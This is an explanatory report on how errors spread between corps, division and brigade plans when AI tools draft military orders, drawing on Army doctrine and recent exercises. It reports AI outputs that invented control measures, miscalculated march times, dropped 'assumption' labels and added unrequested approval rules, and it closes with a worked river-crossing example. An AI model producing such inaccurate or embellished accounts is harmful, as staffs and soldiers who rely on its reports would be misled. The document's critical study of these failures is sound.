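# How planning errors pass between corps, division and brigade headquarters when AI agents help write the plans

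## How corps, divisions and brigades plan the same operation at the same time

When an army prepares a large ground operation, several headquarters write plans for it during the same few days. A corps assigns tasks to its divisions, each division to its brigades, and each brigade to its battalions. A brigade staff takes its boundaries, its timings, the reason for its attack and much of its picture of the enemy from the division's order, and the division staff took much of that from the corps. A mistake by one staff can therefore end up in other staffs' plans.

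Armies have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out a task over several steps, with or without a person reviewing each step. Which plans an agent's mistake reaches and who catches it depend heavily on how the headquarters exchange their work. The U.S. Army describes how headquarters should plan in its doctrine, the published guidance its staffs train on, but a tired staff with a deadline will often do less than doctrine calls for.

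### The four echelons and the seven steps

An echelon is a level of command. A corps, normally under a lieutenant general, commands two or more divisions and tens of thousands of soldiers. A division, under a major general, commands several brigades. The usual fighting brigade is the brigade combat team. *Operational Terms*, the U.S. Army's official dictionary, defines it as a brigade headquarters with at least two maneuver battalions and the supporting units they need. Maneuver battalions are the infantry and armored units that do the close fighting. A battalion, under a lieutenant colonel, has several hundred soldiers in a handful of companies.

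All four have a staff, the officers and soldiers who do the commander's analysis and write his orders. That is why planning in the formal sense stops at battalion. In the U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* (2019), companies and smaller units, which have no formal staff, follow a shorter routine that the commander runs with a few helpers. Headquarters with a staff follow the military decision-making process, which has seven steps:

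1. Receipt of mission: the headquarters learns that it has a new task, alerts its staff, gathers maps and current estimates, and divides up the time.
2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the higher order requires, with which forces, under which limits and on which assumptions.
3. Course of action development: the staff drafts several different ways to carry out the mission.
4. Course of action analysis: the staff plays each draft through against the enemy's likely reactions, usually in a wargame.
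5. Course of action comparison: the staff weighs the drafts against one another on agreed criteria.
6. Course of action approval: the commander picks one, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition: the staff writes the operation order, sends it out and hands the plan to the people who will run the operation.

Staffs generally follow the steps in order, although they may repeat several of them as they learn more. The list has changed little since 1997, when the U.S. Army manual *Staff Organization and Operations* opened with a diagram of the same seven steps under nearly the same names.

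Of these steps, mission analysis and orders production connect a headquarters most closely to those above and below it. In mission analysis, a staff reads the order from the headquarters above and uses it to define its own problem. In orders production, it writes the order that the staff below will read in the same way.

### How one plan fits inside another

An operation order is built around three parts. The mission statement gives the unit's task and its purpose. The commander's intent describes what success looks like at the end of the operation. The concept of operations explains how the subordinate units will work together to achieve it. In its 2019 doctrine, the U.S. Army tells commanders to make sure that these three parts "nest" with those of the headquarters above, so that each echelon's concept serves the purpose of the one over it. Such a plan is called a nested plan.

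An invented division shows the mechanism. The corps wants to get a second division across a river. It therefore orders the first division to seize a bridge, in order to let the second one cross. The division commander gives his three brigades these tasks and purposes:

| Unit | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1st Brigade | Hold the enemy reserve in place south of the town | Keep the reserve away from the bridge |
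| 2nd Brigade | Seize the bridge and the far bank | Let the second division cross |
| 3rd Brigade | Clear the road that leads to the bridge | Let the second division reach the crossing on time |

Only 2nd Brigade carries out the division's main task, but every purpose in the table supports the crossing. Battalion tasks are nested in the same way. A battalion in 1st Brigade might have to block a road junction to stop the enemy reserve from leaving the southern area, and a chain of purposes links that task to the corps commander's river crossing.

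Orders state the purpose of a task so that a subordinate can change what he does when the situation changes. A battalion commander holding a junction to stop the enemy reserve can move if the reserve takes a different road. Knowing the purpose also gives him some protection against a bad order. If he has been given the wrong road but the right purpose, he can correct the error once he notices it. But if the division has misread what the corps wanted, the purpose he receives is also wrong, and even a perfectly nested plan will serve that wrong purpose.

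Orders also contain control measures, which are lines, boundaries, areas and points on the map that regulate what units do and where. A boundary between two brigades sets where each may move and shoot, and other control measures coordinate artillery fire or keep aircraft clear of it. A subordinate has much less freedom to change these measures. He may choose how to take a hill, but he cannot shift the boundary beside it without asking, because a neighbor is planning from the same line. The 2019 doctrine warns planners against "excessive control measures" and quotes the Army's field regulations of 1905: "An order should not trespass on the province of a subordinate."

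Influence also runs upward. A commander has to change his broad idea when his staff or subordinates discover details that make it unworkable, and the doctrine gives the example of a deployment schedule that forces a change in the overall approach. If a brigade finds that it cannot move its vehicles to the start line by dawn, the division has to change its concept. How soon the division learns of the problem depends on how the two headquarters plan together.

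### Seventy-two hours, divided by thirds

The more time a headquarters spends planning, the less it leaves for the units below it. Armies therefore use a rule of thumb called the one-third/two-thirds rule, under which a headquarters takes no more than one third of the time available before an operation for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates.

Suppose a corps receives a mission 72 hours before the operation starts, and every headquarters waits for the finished order from above before it begins planning.

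| Headquarters | Starts planning | Time it uses | Issues its order | Time left for those below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corps | hour 0 | 24 hours | hour 24 | 48 hours |
| Division | hour 24 | 16 hours | hour 40 | 32 hours |
| Brigade | hour 40 | about 10.7 hours | about hour 50.7 | about 21.3 hours |

The battalions get the last 21.3 hours, less than a third of the total. If they also follow the rule, they plan for about 7 hours and leave about 14 to their companies, which need that time to move, rehearse, check equipment and sleep. In general, when *T* hours are available and *n* headquarters plan one after another, *T* × (2/3)ⁿ hours remain.

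That outcome assumes each headquarters uses no more than a third of the time it receives. If the corps takes 36 of the 72 hours instead of 24, and the division and brigade still keep to a third, the division uses 12 hours and the brigade 8. Each battalion is left with 16 hours, more than five fewer than if the corps had kept to its third. If all three headquarters take half of what they receive, the battalions get 9 hours.

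The rule protects planning time for the lower echelons, but it does not increase the total time available. With three headquarters planning above them, battalions will always be left with little time unless they can start before the brigade finishes. Armies plan in parallel largely for this reason.

### Sequential, parallel and collaborative planning

The table above shows sequential planning, in which a subordinate headquarters starts planning only after the higher headquarters completes its plan. This method is slow, but each staff works from a finished order.

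FM 5-0, the Army's 2005 planning manual, defined parallel and collaborative planning. In parallel planning, two or more echelons plan the same operation at nearly the same time. The higher headquarters keeps its subordinates informed by sending warning orders, which are early and incomplete notices of the operation, and other products as its staff completes them. In collaborative planning, the commanders and staffs of two or more echelons interact in real time while they develop their plans for the same operation. They may meet in one tent, talk over a video link or work on a shared map.

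Under parallel planning, a brigade receives the division's conclusions in writing at certain points, usually without the reasoning behind them. Under collaborative planning, the brigade's officers can hear the division staff reason and can interrupt. Before anyone has made a plan that depends on the bridge, they can point out that it will not carry tanks. But they can also adopt the division staff's assumptions along with its conclusions before thinking for themselves.

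The Army has since moved this material from manual to manual, and most of the changes affected only where staffs look things up. In 2010 it turned FM 5-0 into a broader book on planning, preparing, executing and assessing operations. The U.S. Army's *Release of FM 5-0, The Operations Process* (2010) described the manual as "no longer devoted exclusively to planning and orders production". The Army withdrew it in 2012 and published a dedicated planning manual again in May 2022. According to Stenson's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* (2022), the new manual's lead writers moved the military decision-making process, order formats and other planning tools into it from FM 6-0, the manual on commanders and staffs. With its Change 1, the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) replaced six chapters and four appendices of the 2014 FM 6-0.

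The official definition of collaborative planning has changed. The 2005 wording concerned interaction between commanders and staffs. The third edition of *Operational Terms*, which compiles the terms that the Army has approved for its manuals, describes headquarters at different levels that work together live and exchange "information, perceptions, and ideas" while each writes its own plan. The newer wording adds what they share and makes explicit that the exchange produces several plans. A division that explains to its brigades how it reads the enemy's intentions fits this definition, whether or not that reading is correct.

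In practice the two methods overlap. According to 2019 U.S. Army doctrine, staffs often begin planning before the higher headquarters has an approved plan or order, which requires "active collaboration with the higher headquarters and parallel planning among echelons". A division may exchange documents with its brigades for most of a day and bring their commanders together for an hour when their views matter most.

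Some officers think that planning procedure should require this contact between headquarters. *For the employment of the integrated battle procedure* (Government of Canada, 2025), a Canadian Army article, proposes adding steps to that army's planning routine, which it calls battle procedure. In the current routine, a commander receives the warning order, makes a quick study of time and map, receives his orders and then analyzes the mission. The added steps are meant to force levels of command to interact, and so maintain the constant communication that collaborative planning needs. They make sense only if staffs would otherwise talk too little, which seems likely because each staff has its own deadline. However, the article argues for the new steps without testing them.

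### Three warning orders, from corps to battalion

Warning orders make parallel planning possible. Under the seven-step process, a headquarters issues three before the operation order: after receipt of mission, after mission analysis and after the commander approves a course of action. Each contains more than the last. The exchange between a corps and one of its divisions runs as follows.

| What the corps has finished | What its message typically contains | What the division can do with it |
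|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Type of operation, general location, first timeline, any movement or reconnaissance to begin at once | Alert its staff, collect maps and estimates, warn its brigades |
| Mission analysis | The corps's mission and intent, its area of operations, its main questions about the enemy, an updated timeline | Study the terrain and the enemy, and begin its own mission analysis |
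| Approval of a course of action | The concept of operations and the principal tasks of each division | Complete its mission analysis and develop its own courses of action |
| Orders production | The full operation order | Check its draft plan against the order, correct it and finish |

The division writes three warning orders of its own for its brigades, and each brigade writes three for its battalions. A diagram in the 2005 manual shows the planning processes of corps, division, brigade and battalion side by side, with each echelon starting a little later than the one above. At a given moment, the corps staff may be writing its order while the division staff compares courses of action, the brigade staff is still analyzing its mission and a battalion staff has just begun planning.

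If each headquarters in the same 72-hour example passes on a first warning order within an hour of hearing about the operation, the division knows by hour 1, the brigade by hour 2 and the battalions by hour 3. Under sequential planning, the battalions would have heard nothing until nearly hour 51. They now have 69 hours' notice instead of 21, even though the brigade's finished order may reach them no earlier. They can use the extra two days to repair vehicles, draw ammunition, study the ground and move closer to the start line.

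The lower headquarters cannot use all of their time to plan, because the information they need from above arrives late. If the corps completes its mission analysis at hour 7 and its commander chooses a course of action at hour 19, the division does not know its task for certain until hour 19, since that task is part of the course of action. From hour 7 its staff can study the river and the roads, guess that the division will have to take the bridge, and draft a plan on that guess. But anything it drafts before hour 19 rests on a decision the corps commander has not made, so the staff may have to redo the work.

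Parallel planning also produces many documents. A corps with three divisions, each with three brigades, has thirteen headquarters at brigade level and above. If each issues three warning orders and one operation order, they write 52 documents, most of which repeat, adapt or extend something from the echelon above. Much of this is routine drafting that staffs are likely to hand to an agent.

### Backbriefs

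Orders and warning orders go down the chain. The main formal check that comes back up is the backbrief, in which a subordinate commander who has done some planning explains to the higher commander how he intends to carry out the order. The confirmation brief takes place earlier, immediately after the order, when the subordinate has no plan of his own yet. In it he restates his understanding of the intent, his tasks and his relation to neighboring units.

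A backbrief can reveal two kinds of error. The subordinate may have misunderstood the order. For example, the commander of 1st Brigade explains how he will destroy the enemy reserve, and the division commander tells him that he only has to keep it away from the bridge. The order itself may also be wrong, and the division commander may notice from the brigade's plan a problem that his own staff missed, such as two brigades needing the same road on the same night.

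The timing of a backbrief limits what anyone can do about an error it reveals. In the sequential schedule above, the brigades plan from hour 40 to about hour 51. By hour 48, they have a plan developed enough for the division commander to examine in a backbrief, but they have used three quarters of their planning time. If the division's order is wrong, every brigade has built on the error for eight hours and has less than three left to rebuild its plan. An earlier backbrief leaves more time for repair but gives the commander less of a plan to examine. Parallel planning eases this somewhat, since the brigades have a rough plan to brief sooner.

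### NATO's version of the three methods

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations*, which took effect in June 2026, uses the same three terms and describes them much as American doctrine does. In parallel planning, the echelons begin "staggered only by brief time lapses", supported by warning orders and planning guidance. Collaborative planning requires permanent interaction between two or more echelons. The doctrine mainly addresses the operational level, where a headquarters plans a whole campaign with land, air and sea forces. Most corps and brigade work is below that level.

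NATO also lists advantages and disadvantages for each method. Sequential planning takes a long time, but it produces detailed results and lowers the risk that a subordinate headquarters works from an obsolete picture or plan, so it better suits plans prepared well before a crisis. Parallel planning suits cases where time is very short, but it requires more coordination and assured communications, and it poses some risk to the reliability of the plan. Collaborative planning is quick and produces more coherent plans, and subordinate commanders can contribute ideas that the senior commander and his staff had not considered. However, it increases the risk of groupthink, the tendency of people who work closely together to stop questioning a shared view, and it can lead to micromanagement and too much information where staffs do not manage the flow with discipline.

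NATO also gives the higher headquarters a more formal check than a backbrief. A component command (the headquarters for the land, air or maritime part of the force) submits its course of action to the operational headquarters for validation and approval. The operational headquarters then combines the approved component plans into one.

One NATO doctrine publication says that collaborative planning brings in what the senior staff missed and, a few lines later, warns that it may lead everyone to think alike. Both claims are the judgments of experienced planners. NATO gives no figures for either effect and doesn't indicate which is stronger.

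## What AI tools do in headquarters planning, and the errors reported so far

American military staffs already use AI widely, though the published figures don't separate planning from other office work. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives its workforce access to commercial language models, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to the platform for document-heavy planning and logistics work, according to *The Machine Staff* in War on the Rocks. More than a year earlier, the Center for Army Lessons Learned was advising units on planning with two older tools, CamoGPT and NIPRGPT, in *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025). Evidence of how such tools affect plans comes mainly from a few exercises, and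 people who ran or took part in them wrote most of the reports.

### Drafting aids and unreviewed agents

An officer using a drafting aid gives the model a document and corrects the draft it returns before anyone relies on it. An agent working without review uses its own output from each step in the next. It might extract the brigade's tasks from a division order, build a timeline around them, write a warning order and send it to the battalions. If it misread a task, the battalions would receive the wrong task before any officer had checked the agent's work.

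The word "agent" does not show which arrangement a headquarters uses. Army Cyber Command has been building agents since April 2026 for roles such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human still checks all their work and that his staff decides task by task what the agents may later do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Those agents run and defend networks and do not write ground plans. Agent Network, a Pentagon system launched in June 2026, is closer to planning. War on the Rocks describes it as continuously scanning intelligence and operational systems and producing options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. At that speed, a person can judge the options but can hardly have read the steps that led to them.

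Military writers disagree about how much to use AI agents. Nichols, who runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, wants the department to organize agents under commanders and qualify them on real missions. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, expect groups of agents to take an active part in designing operations, though their argument is conceptual. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, object that language models in Army War College experiments could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember material beyond a limited amount of text. An agent would have to do many such tasks in sequence. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and nothing later corrects an error, it will complete ten steps without an error only about 60% of the time. Models have improved since those experiments, so their accuracy per step may be higher, but the Army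 has not published a figure for planning.

### A brigade staff at Fort Polk

The most detailed account of AI in Army planning comes from the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. In April 2026 the brigade trained against the resident opposing force at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described their planning in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Staff, Human Command*. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, took questions from reporters in June, and Wright (2026) published the transcript in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*.

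Bell said his personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics sections each built a bot from a large language model, using doctrine and the brigade's own procedures and formats. He described this as training the models. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) describes it as feeding doctrine into the models, which may mean only that the staff gave them documents to consult. Neither Bell nor the captains named the planning tools.

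The captains list five uses:

| Point in the process | What the staff put in | What came out | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | The division's operation order and supporting products | Tasks, limits on the brigade, command relationships, deadlines | Interpreted and checked the list |
| Mission analysis | Planning documents, in a separate tool | A structured first draft of the analysis | Confirmed the essential tasks, judged assumptions and risks |
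| After the staff had built its concept | A transcript of the plans officer explaining the operation aloud | A first draft of the brigade order | Devised the concept and explained it |
| Orders production | The finished scheme of maneuver | Warning orders, order paragraphs, timelines, first drafts of synchronization tools | Assessed the quality of the plan |
| Before the synchronization meeting | Prompts from the executive officer | Pointed questions about weaknesses in the plan | Took the questions into the meeting |

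The third use, turning a spoken plan into a draft order, interested the captains most. About twelve hours into one planning cycle, the plans officer stood at a map with a headset and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes after he finished, the staff had a draft order in the correct format. The officers supplied the tactical ideas, but the tool had to turn their speech into unit names, times and lines on a map, and a small error in any of these can change what a battalion does.

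The brigade published a complete warning order within an hour of receiving the division's order, according to the Modern War Institute article. Bell put it at under half an hour. The captains also report three full brigade orders, each finished in about 23 hours and within the one-third/two-thirds rule. If 23 hours was a third or less of the time available, the brigade had at least 69 hours and left its battalions at least 46. In Wright's transcript, Bell adds that the staff spent a little over four hours on wargaming on average, and that it finished the order for the defense 72 hours ahead of time. Brigades there usually publish that order at about the time enemy reconnaissance begins. (Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) gives the 72 hours as the battalions' lead; in the transcript it is the brigade's.)

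It is hard to say how much of that speed came from AI. The brigade had spent a year working the tools into its planning, and a staff that practices its procedures for a year would probably get faster anyway. No comparable staff planned the same operation without AI.

### The errors the section chiefs found

The captains saw four kinds of error in the tools' output during the planning cycle:

- **Wrong unit designations.** A draft named the wrong unit.
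- **Inverted phase lines.** A phase line is a line on the map that commanders use to control and coordinate movement. The captains do not explain "inverted", but it presumably means that the tool put the lines in the wrong order.
- **Invented control measures.** The names sounded plausible but did not exist in the original order.
- **Wrong time-distance figures.** Calculations of how long a movement would take were off by 30 to 60 minutes. A column of vehicles at 20 kilometers an hour covers 10 to 20 kilometers in that time.

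In the Modern War Institute article, the captains warn that any one of these errors, in a published order, could cause a missed linkup or friendly fire. An officer can find an invented control measure by comparing the draft with the division's order, but he has to recalculate the march to find a wrong march time. Because the draft is correctly formatted and fluently written, he has no hint of where to look. The captains call this problem "hidden confidence" and consider it the most dangerous failure they observed.

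The captains say the section chiefs caught the errors because the chiefs refused to treat AI output as validated. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the captains do not say how many errors there were, how many pages were checked or how long an error stayed in a draft. They also do not describe anyone auditing the published orders afterward, so an error that every section chief missed would not be on their list.

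A staff could estimate how many errors it has missed in a draft by having two officers check it separately. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 8 that the first also found. The second officer has found two thirds of the errors the first found, so those 10 are probably about two thirds of all the errors, which would put the total at 15. Together the officers found 14, so about one remains. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for both officers to see, as a plausible but false name might be.

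The brigade also used AI for work other than orders. Drone sensors produced more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days, and Bell said that AI processed all of them. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each report would need nearly 21 hours a day to read them. The staff may have checked samples or the resulting summaries, but Bell did not describe how, and he gave no error figures. A mistake in this picture of the enemy could enter a plan even if every paragraph of the brigade's order was checked against the division's.

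Checking a plan also takes some willingness to overrule the tool that wrote it. In a game at the Army War College in July 2025, a team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running on GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the players noticed the flaw thirty minutes into the game, and one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." The episode delayed the team's corrections, and the team nearly lost the game as a result. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old. But the weakness in this case was partly the player's, and a better model would not necessarily remove it, because people may defer more readily to a tool they have seen get most things right.

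The captains conclude from their own experience that a brigade should name who validates each class of product, control versions and keep a single authoritative source before it adopts AI. They also claim that a brigade that uses AI without these safeguards is worse off than one that doesn't use AI. They did not observe such a brigade, so this is a judgment. Their tools also ran on a connected, unclassified network that no enemy was trying to disrupt.

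### An AI system in the place of the corps

At Fort Polk, the headquarters that received the division's order used the AI tools. In an exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College, an AI system instead played the corps above the 25th Infantry Division. For two weeks, 61 students acted as the division's staff in a simulated river crossing. Thad Weist, a retired lieutenant colonel who teaches tactics at the college, described the exercise in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

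The college turned to AI because it was short of people. The cell meant to play the corps consisted of one medical service officer, who was not an expert in targeting or intelligence collection. The faculty used the Vantage data platform and two ontologies, which are structured data stores that define each item and how it relates to the others. Together they held doctrine, the original corps order, the division's own products and intelligence summaries from previous years. The system used this material to write daily updates on three divisions, reports of damage to the enemy, and new demands on the students. When the faculty simulated a neighboring division falling 12 hours behind, the system produced two new priority intelligence requirements, which are the questions about the enemy that a commander most needs answered. Both concerned a possible gap at the boundary between units.

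The staff then fed the system's summaries back into it. By the third day it was giving the enemy's order of march and tempo, and recommending key objectives projected five days ahead. Weist calls this iterative learning and the most significant discovery of the exercise. A simpler description is that the system had more text to consult, including its own. Reusing the summaries can keep the account consistent from day to day, but it adds no new observation of the enemy. If Monday's summary puts an artillery battalion on the wrong bank of the river, Tuesday's forecast may repeat the error, and by Wednesday two documents would give the same wrong location.

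Such an error would be hard to see in an exercise like this. The AI corps supplied much of the enemy situation, so a report that the division had destroyed a rocket launcher counted as true in the exercise if the faculty accepted it. In a real operation, the launcher might still be there. Weist published no count of errors and does not report whether the students ever challenged the corps.

In Weist's exercise, intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, up from rarely more than three in earlier years. They included updated commander's intent, which the brigade at Fort Polk had not let AI work on at all. Weist warns that staffs under time pressure may accept such products uncritically, and that the system could produce plausible but false damage assessments and threat projections even with doctrine to draw on. The exercise used a fictional corps and trained a staff in running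 an operation after the orders were out, but it is still the clearest public example of an AI system writing guidance that a staff one echelon down then had to use.

### COA-GPT and the dispute over courses of action

COA-GPT, an Army Research Laboratory program, is meant to develop courses of action, the step that Bell's staff kept for itself. In the version described in *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024), a commander enters information about the mission as text and images, and a language model produces initial courses of action within seconds. The commander can then comment, and the program revises them. The model works from excerpts of doctrine placed in its input, without further training. Goecks tested the program against an expert human and other algorithms in a militarized version of the computer game StarCraft II. This tests whether a plan works in a game with fixed rules, but not whether it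 agrees with orders from a corps and leaves workable tasks for three brigades, as a division plan must.

The laboratory took COA-GPT, which it still calls a testbed, to Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin, California, from July 17 to 29, 2026. According to DVIDS, the U.S. military's news service, leaders at several echelons can draw on a shared map to direct "agentic AI". The laboratory hopes this will reduce miscommunication between people and machines. The shared map would also give those leaders a common place to make or notice a mistake. The announcement came out on the experiment's last day and contains no results. It also leaves out which echelons were involved, who reviewed the agents' work, and how often a plan was wrong.

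Bell left this step to his officers because, he said, language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". He did allow AI to look for weaknesses in a course of action once the staff had written it. The captains in the Modern War Institute article think the commander should decide where to mass forces and how much risk to take, a reason that would apply even if the models were much better.

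Tests of the technical claim have had mixed results. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's AIP platform to write battalion courses of action for scenarios drafted by senior military professionals. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its outputs were inconsistent and it handled map graphics poorly. In a mission analysis experiment at the Command and General Staff College, reported by Small Wars Journal (2026), AI sped up tasks that were mostly text but was also weak on graphics.

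The Air Force got a far better result at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. An AI system wrote courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable, meaning they could work within limits such as fuel and the forces available. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action were rated viable. But War on the Rocks notes that the vendor had cleaned the data and translated the narrative material before the software received the problem. A brigade staff has to do that preparation itself, working from a long order that division writes in prose, with map overlays. Some of the errors at Fort Polk may have arisen at this stage. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that the algorithms could still propose nonsensical options in another Air Force sprint at Nellis, on matching weapons to targets.

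### No published trial across linked headquarters

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public account of a trial that year that tracked errors passing between linked headquarters when AI agents helped write their plans. The armed forces may have run one without publishing it.

In April 2026, I Corps used live data and AI-enhanced systems in Operation Courage Lethality, which involved units in Hawaii, Alaska, Australia and several other places. The 25th and 4th Infantry Divisions are working with a new command-and-control system that includes AI. *LANPAC 2026* (EIN Presswire, 2026) describes both efforts but does not mention planning agents. Also in April 2026, XVIII Airborne Corps tested AI and data sharing in the Scarlet Dragon exercise, according to a caption in Noll and McConnell's *Designing AI Integration*.

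Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* claims that time saving for planning agents and cites results from the Thunderforge project at the U.S. commands for the Pacific and Europe. Each command is responsible for its own region, and neither plans from the other's orders. The 36 percent figure, even if accurate, measures planning speed, not errors.

At Fort Polk, the captains knew which errors their own section chiefs had caught before the orders went out. They did not report whether the division's order contained errors when it reached them, or whether the battalions later found errors in the brigade's order.

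## What it means for a plan to inherit an error

A brigade's plan can be wrong because the division's order was wrong. It can also be wrong because the brigade staff misread a correct order or made a mistake of its own, and correcting the division's order would then help nobody. A plan inherits an error when three conditions hold:

1. The product from the higher headquarters is wrong.
2. The subordinate plan relies on the part that is wrong.
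3. The subordinate plan would have been different if that part had been right.

Much of an order consists of instructions, which are neither true nor false, so an order counts as wrong here if it misstates a fact that the staff could have known, contains a miscalculation, or departs from what the commander decided. An order that accurately records a bad decision is not wrong in this sense. For example, if a corps commander chooses to cross a river by night and the crossing fails, the plan was poor, but his divisions had a correct copy of it. An order also does not become wrong because the enemy destroys a bridge the day after the corps issues it.

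A plan relies on a figure if the staff used that figure to work out something else, such as when to attack or how much ammunition to carry. A division that only copies the figure into its own order for information has not relied on it, although one of its brigades may rely on it later.

The third condition concerns what units do, where, when and with what. Nobody can observe it directly, because it is about a plan that the staff never wrote. To apply it, someone has to reconstruct how the planners got from the order to their own tasks and timings. Errors can also travel upward, for example when a division bases its plan on a brigade's incorrect fuel report. The same conditions then apply with the headquarters reversed.

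### Errors that only look inherited

A subordinate plan inherited an error if correcting the higher order, and changing nothing else, would have kept the error out of the plan.

A common-cause error fails this test. Suppose a division and its brigade both calculate march times with a tool that assumes trucks drive faster than they do. Correcting the division's order would not correct the brigade's figures, because the brigade did not take them from the division. An inherited error and a common-cause error can both put the same wrong number in both orders, so telling them apart requires a record of where the brigade got its number.

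A misread order also fails the test, because the order itself has no error to correct. According to the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a 2020 reference guide for staffs, a staff that misinterprets a higher order loses time, and a staff may also find "difficulties and contradictions in the higher order" itself. A confused commander must seek clarification immediately, through a request for information or a liaison officer, whom one headquarters posts to another to represent it.

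Contradictory orders are a borderline case. If the main text of a division order gives a road to one brigade and an annex gives it to another, a brigade that plans from the wrong passage has inherited an error, because its plan relied on a part of the order that was wrong. This is so even though a more careful reader would have asked about the contradiction. When a division misunderstands a correct corps order, the mistake is the division's own, but the brigades that plan from the division's order inherit it.

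Assumptions are harder to classify. A corps staff may not know whether a shelled bridge can still carry tanks, so it writes in its order that it assumes the bridge can. Under U.S. Army guidance, an assumption should be valid (likely to be true) and necessary (planning cannot continue without it). While it remains both, leaders treat it as a fact. The staff keeps trying to confirm it and prepares a branch, an alternative plan in case it proves false.

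If the bridge turns out to be too weak, the division's plan fails, and that plan would have been different had the corps known. But the corps order was not wrong, because it accurately stated what the corps did not know and gave the division the chance to prepare for a weak bridge. The order would be wrong if the assumption had never been reasonable, for instance because corps engineers had already inspected the bridge and found it too weak.

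A broad assumption also contains smaller ones. In the Army's example, a division commander assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days. That depends on its preparation, loading and travel time, usable ports and airfields, the weather and the enemy. Similarly, assuming that a bridge will carry tanks means assuming that the ramps at both ends will too, and that nobody has mined them. A subordinate who accepts the broad assumption also accepts the smaller ones, usually without seeing them listed. The guide warns that an unstated assumption may often be more dangerous than a stated one that proves false.

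### When a summary drops the word "assume"

Now suppose an agent at the division condenses the corps order for the brigades and writes, "The bridge will carry tanks." The corps order is still correct, but the division's summary is wrong because it states as fact something nobody knows. A staff plans on a sound assumption as if it were a fact, so the label "assumption" was the brigade's main reason to keep checking the bridge and to prepare a branch in case it can't carry tanks.

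With the label, 2nd Brigade would have sent engineers to look at the bridge or planned a second crossing site, but without it the brigade does neither. Its plan therefore contains an inherited error from the moment the staff writes it, even if the bridge later proves strong enough, because the plan lacks a precaution that a correct summary would have prompted. If the brigade would have ignored the label anyway, the third condition fails and the brigade has not inherited an error. The carelessness is then the brigade's own error, and restoring the label would not fix it.

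Language models sometimes drop the label "unverified" when they condense text. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026), ordinary summarizers dropped it in 10 to 13% of outputs, while programs that compress an agent's notes for storage dropped it in 36 to 90%. The compressors were small models, and the claims were about permission for actions such as sharing data, so the rates may be quite different for a capable model summarizing a corps order.

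A summary can also add a rule. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines the notes that a long-running agent writes for itself before it discards most of its earlier history. In one case, the agent's summary turned a rejection into a requirement for approval that the record did not contain. A division's agent could similarly add that 2nd Brigade needs corps approval before it crosses the river, and the brigade would then wait for permission it does not need.

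### Four errors in one corps order

The river crossing gives a fuller example. As before, the first division's 2nd Brigade seizes the bridge so that the second division can cross, while 1st Brigade holds off the enemy reserve and 3rd Brigade clears the road. Two phase lines run parallel to the river, Ash two kilometers short of it and Birch five kilometers beyond it.

An agent drafts the corps order, and the corps staff misses four errors. According to the Modern War Institute article, the section chiefs at Fort Polk caught errors of the same four kinds in their own brigade's drafts.

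| Item | What the corps order should contain | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing time | The second division starts to cross at 05:00 | The second division starts to cross at 04:00 |
| Phase lines | The first division attacks across Ash and stops at Birch; corps artillery may fire beyond Birch without asking | The first division attacks across Birch and stops at Ash; corps artillery may fire beyond Ash without asking |
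| Control measure | The two divisions agree on where the second will pass through the first | The second division passes through the first at Passage Point 14, which is not on any map |
| Unit designation | The 12th Engineer Company, which has bridging equipment, joins the first division | The 21st Engineer Company, which builds roads, joins the first division |

The second division leaves its assembly area at 02:00 and has to drive 60 kilometers to the river. At 20 kilometers an hour, which is about right for these roads at night, it arrives at 05:00. The agent used 30 kilometers an hour and got a crossing time of 04:00.

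The first division plans backward from that time. Its 2nd Brigade needs two hours to take the bridge and the far bank, so it attacks at 02:00 instead of 03:00, and 1st Brigade engages the enemy reserve half an hour before the attack. The division also plans an hour of smoke to hide the crossing, starting at 04:00. When the first vehicles of the second division arrive, 2nd Brigade has been alone on the far bank for an hour and the smoke is running out. Nothing in the first division's order looks odd, because every time in it follows correctly from 04:00.

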